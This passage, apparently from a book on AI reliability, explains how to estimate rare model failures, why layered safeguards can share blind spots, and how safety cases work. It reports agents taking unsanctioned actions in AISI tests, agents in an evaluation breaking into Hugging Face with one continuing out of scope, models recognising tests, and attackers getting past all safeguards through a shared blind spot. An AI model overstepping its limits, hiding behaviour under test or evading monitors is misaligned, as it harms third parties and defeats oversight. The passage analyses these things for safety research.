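An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, so a low failure rate offers protection only if the failing inputs are hard to reach. In some high-dimensional spaces, they are close to almost every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved this for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. Take a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, and suppose a system fails on one millionth of it:

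1. The squares of a point's 10,000 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 0.01 in size. Over random points, each coordinate follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.01.
2. Suppose the failures form a cap, the set of all points whose first coordinate is above some height. For the cap to hold one millionth of the sphere, that height must be 4.75 standard deviations, or 0.0475.
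3. A random point has a first coordinate close to zero, so it is only about 0.0475 from the cap. Two random points are about 1.41 apart.
4. A theorem in geometry states that, of all sets with a given share of the sphere, a cap is the furthest from a random point on average. Any other set of failures with the same share is at least as close.

For any system, the average distance from a random input to the nearest failure is therefore at most about 0.05 radii. Making failures rarer increases this distance only slowly.

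| Share of inputs that fail | Greatest possible average distance to a failure, in 10,000 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.023 |
| 1 in a million | 0.048 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.060 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.070 |

To push the average distance up to half a radius, the failure share would have to fall to around 10⁻⁵⁸⁰. (The published proof is a sketch that uses the bell curve as an approximation, and one line has an extra factor of √2 that the geometry doesn't require. Neither changes the conclusion.)

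As with changes to a model's weights, random steps would almost never reach these failures, but an attacker who knows the right direction can reach them directly.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained networks to tell apart two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A ReLU network made no errors on 20 million random points. But a search that followed the network's gradients found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

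A simpler network, which squares its inputs instead of using ReLU neurons, shows how little sampling can reveal. It is perfect exactly when 500 numbers computed from its weights all lie between 0.59 and 1, which can be checked immediately. After training on a million examples, the network made no errors on another 20 million random points, but 325 of the 500 numbers were outside the range, so it does make errors. Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. At 1,000 trials per second, showing by sampling that an error rate is below 10⁻²⁰ would take about 10 billion years.

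The theorem doesn't apply to a system that never fails. When the same simple network was trained on 50 million examples, all 500 numbers fell inside the range, so it had no errors for an attacker to find. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to build a robust classifier for the two spheres. Any rule that compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 also works and tolerates disturbances of up to 0.15.

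Real inputs also aren't spread evenly over a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that images may lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, and that distance between pixel values is a poor measure of what people see as similar. Using images of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set containing 1% of the images at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Geometry therefore doesn't force errors to be as close as that network's, and a better training method could move them further away without reducing their number.

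Similar theorems exist for text. Saeed Mahloujifar, Dimitrios Diochnos and Mohammad Mahmoody proved results of this kind in 2018 for inputs made of many independent parts. Suppose each of n tokens is drawn independently and a share μ of all the resulting texts causes a failure. A standard inequality then shows that, on average, an attacker needs to change at most

√(n · ln(1/μ) / 2)

tokens to reach a failing text. With 10,000 tokens and a failure share of one in a million, this is 263 tokens, or less than 3% of the text. But the words of real prose depend on each other, and changing 263 of them may turn a sensible document into nonsense. The theorem also shows only that a failing text is nearby, and the attacker still has to find it.

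### Infinitely many failures with almost no probability

Research on hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods, shows why the number of inputs a model gets wrong can be a misleading measure of how often it fails. Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that every computable language model must give wrong answers to infinitely many inputs for some task. Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues replied in 2025 that enough good training data can still make the total probability of those inputs negligible.

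A system can fail on infinitely many inputs and still fail very rarely. Suppose it takes strings of any length from 100 bits up and fails on exactly one string of each length. If all strings of the same length are equally likely, its failure rate is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. At 1,000 decisions per second, it would run on average for far longer than the age of the universe before failing.

The failures in this example are also far from most inputs. Only one 10,000-bit string fails, and a random string differs from it in about 5,000 places. The results on spheres and texts put failures close to typical inputs only when the failing share isn't extremely small. A share of one in a million is large enough, but 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ isn't. An attacker who learns the failing string can still enter it.

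A proof that some failures must exist doesn't show that users will encounter them. But the argument that such failures are rare may not hold for a real model, because it depends on having enough good data and on future inputs resembling that data.

### Estimating rates too low to sample

Importance sampling can find rare failures with fewer samples by drawing more inputs from where failures are likely, then correcting the estimated failure rate for the oversampling. The gripper network with the hidden spike fails on 0.05% of inputs between −1 and 1. If a tester suspects the region from 0.5 to 0.6 and samples only there, about 1% of the samples fail. The region is one twentieth of the domain, so the tester divides 1% by 20 and gets the correct overall rate of 0.05%. A thousand samples from this region give about ten failures, whereas a thousand from the whole domain give an average of 0.5.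 But a tester who samples only from 0.3 to 0.4 will find no failures and may estimate the rate as zero.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this method on transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a model would rank a given token first when its input was a random string of tokens of a certain kind, such as words from computer code. They used 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true rates, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

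Two of the methods used the network's gradients to search for inputs that produce the chosen token. Another method, which didn't need to find such an input, recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, on the assumption that the two parts vary independently. The search methods gave better estimates.

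Searching for an input that causes a failure can't always work. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled summary of its input. The chance of any particular output is easy to estimate because the outputs behave like random numbers, but finding an input that produces it is infeasible. Methods that extrapolate from ordinary activity can handle this case, but they can miss a fault that leaves no trace in that activity. For example, the gripper's usual forces never exceed 1 and give no sign of the spike at 0.55.

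In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the ranking of these methods depends on how they are scored. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a developer wouldn't know in practice. Without this adjustment, the search methods often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

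Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ might consist of nine steps, each with a one in ten chance once the previous step has happened. A thousand samples at each step are enough to estimate each chance fairly well, and multiplying the nine estimates gives an estimate for the whole event. The method's estimates were closer to the truth on average than those of the recombination method, but they varied more from token to token. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the recombination method may be preferable when an underestimate is much worse than a false alarm, as it would be for a catastrophic failure.

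All of these tests used small models, single-token outputs and artificial inputs. Angell and colleagues came closer to a real safety question by estimating the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed request. They shifted the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. This gave about the same estimates as ordinary sampling but took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) takes a similar approach but creates the unsafe version by changing the model's weights.

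Angell and colleagues checked these estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, so the checks only cover probabilities down to about one in 10,000. Some of their published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4. These lower estimates may be right, but no direct count supports them. If the original model gives a kind of harmful response that the unsafe version rarely gives, the estimate will usually be too low.

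Another approach uses the worst results from a small test to predict the worst results from a much larger one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each query in a test set was to produce a harmful output, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of queries rises tenfold. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 a probability of 10⁻¹. A model can therefore look safe on 1,000 queries even though extrapolating from the same results shows a much higher risk of harmful output at 100,000.

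When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they sampled, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. They also assumed that deployment queries come from the same source as test queries, so the forecasts don't cover attackers who adapt to the model.

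### Failures seen in tests and incidents

Some failures are common enough to find without any of these methods. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found 19 unsanctioned actions in its August 2026 runs. They occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 4% to 15%.

The run is the right unit to count, because actions within a run aren't independent. Counting each action as a separate trial would make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the 19 actions had occurred at random across the 122 runs, about 18 runs would have contained at least one. Only 10 did, so the actions were clustered. An agent that has exceeded its instructions once may be more likely to do so again, or some tasks may have led to several such actions.

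The 8% applies to the tasks, tools and instructions that AISI used, and it isn't an estimate of how often agents exceed their instructions in ordinary work. It does show that such actions are common enough to observe. If AISI had seen no unsanctioned actions, it could have concluded from the rule of three only that they happened in fewer than about 2.5% of runs, so a test of this size can detect a common problem but can't rule out a rare one.

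Testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. One agent, whose reasoning Großmann quotes from METR's investigation, noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. The 700 cases are therefore not independent evidence of how often an agent breaks its limits. The incident also shows a practical limit on the rule of three, since nobody can safely run billions of trials of a dangerous task unless failures stay inside the test.

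### Three safeguards and a shared blind spot

Developers often combine several imperfect safeguards. Suppose a model's training, a filter on its outputs and a separate monitor each fail to stop 1% of harmful actions. If they fail independently, all three miss a harmful action with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now suppose none of the three safeguards can stop a certain type of harmful action, perhaps because developers trained all three on the same examples. Each safeguard still misses 1% of harmful actions overall, so testing each one separately gives the same results as before.

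| Share of harmful actions in the shared blind spot | Missed by each safeguard | Missed by all three | Harmful actions that get through, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.0001% | 1 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% | 101 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% | 1,001 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 10,000 |

If the safeguards share a blind spot that contains one in 10,000 harmful actions, together they miss about 100 times as many as the calculation with independent failures suggests. In the last row, the second and third safeguards add no protection. An attacker who discovers the blind spot can get past all the safeguards every time, even if the blind spot is small.

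Aircraft designers had hoped to reach very high reliability by having separate teams write several versions of a program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. The benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and Butler and Finelli also argued that confirming independence at very low failure rates takes as much testing as measuring the reliability directly. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested the independence assumption in 1986 with 27 versions of one program, written separately by students at two universities. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. Some problems were harder than others, and different people made mistakes on the same ones.

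AI safeguards have more reasons to fail together. A monitor may be a copy of the model it watches or may have learned from similar text, so a prompt that misleads one may mislead the other. Developers can reduce this overlap by using different kinds of safeguards, such as a firewall that blocks all outside connections however persuasive the model's outputs are. Developers can also test all the safeguards together on the same harmful actions. By the rule of three, they would need to test 3 million harmful actions, and stop every one, to show that fewer than one in a million gets through.

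### Safety cases

OpenAI proposed safety cases in September 2026. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have long prepared them. The operator has to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion instead of passing a fixed list of tests, and a reviewer can challenge each step.

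*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four main types of argument that an AI system is safe. A developer can argue that the system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system would behave well even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. The first argument becomes harder to make as models become more capable. The third can fail if a model recognises when it is being tested.

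A safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, can combine proofs with test results. For example, a company that wants an AI agent to manage its files could prove that a small program blocks every command to delete a backup, measure how often a monitor catches other harmful commands, and hire people to look for weaknesses in both. The proof covers every command the agent might send, while the measured rate applies only to commands like those in the tests. Writing out the safety case makes clear which evidence supports each claim and what must be true for the test results to apply.

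A calculated failure probability can't be more certain than the assumptions behind it. Suppose a company calculates a one in a million chance of a serious failure, but there is a 1% chance that a key assumption is wrong, such as that two safeguards fail independently. If the chance of failure would then be 1%, the overall chance is about 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. That is 100 times the calculated figure, and nearly all of the risk comes from the doubtful assumption. More tests of the kind already done would hardly change this estimate, so the company would learn more by testing the two safeguards together.

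A badly made safety case can also create false confidence. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but a 2009 official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found it full of errors and concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for decades without such an accident.
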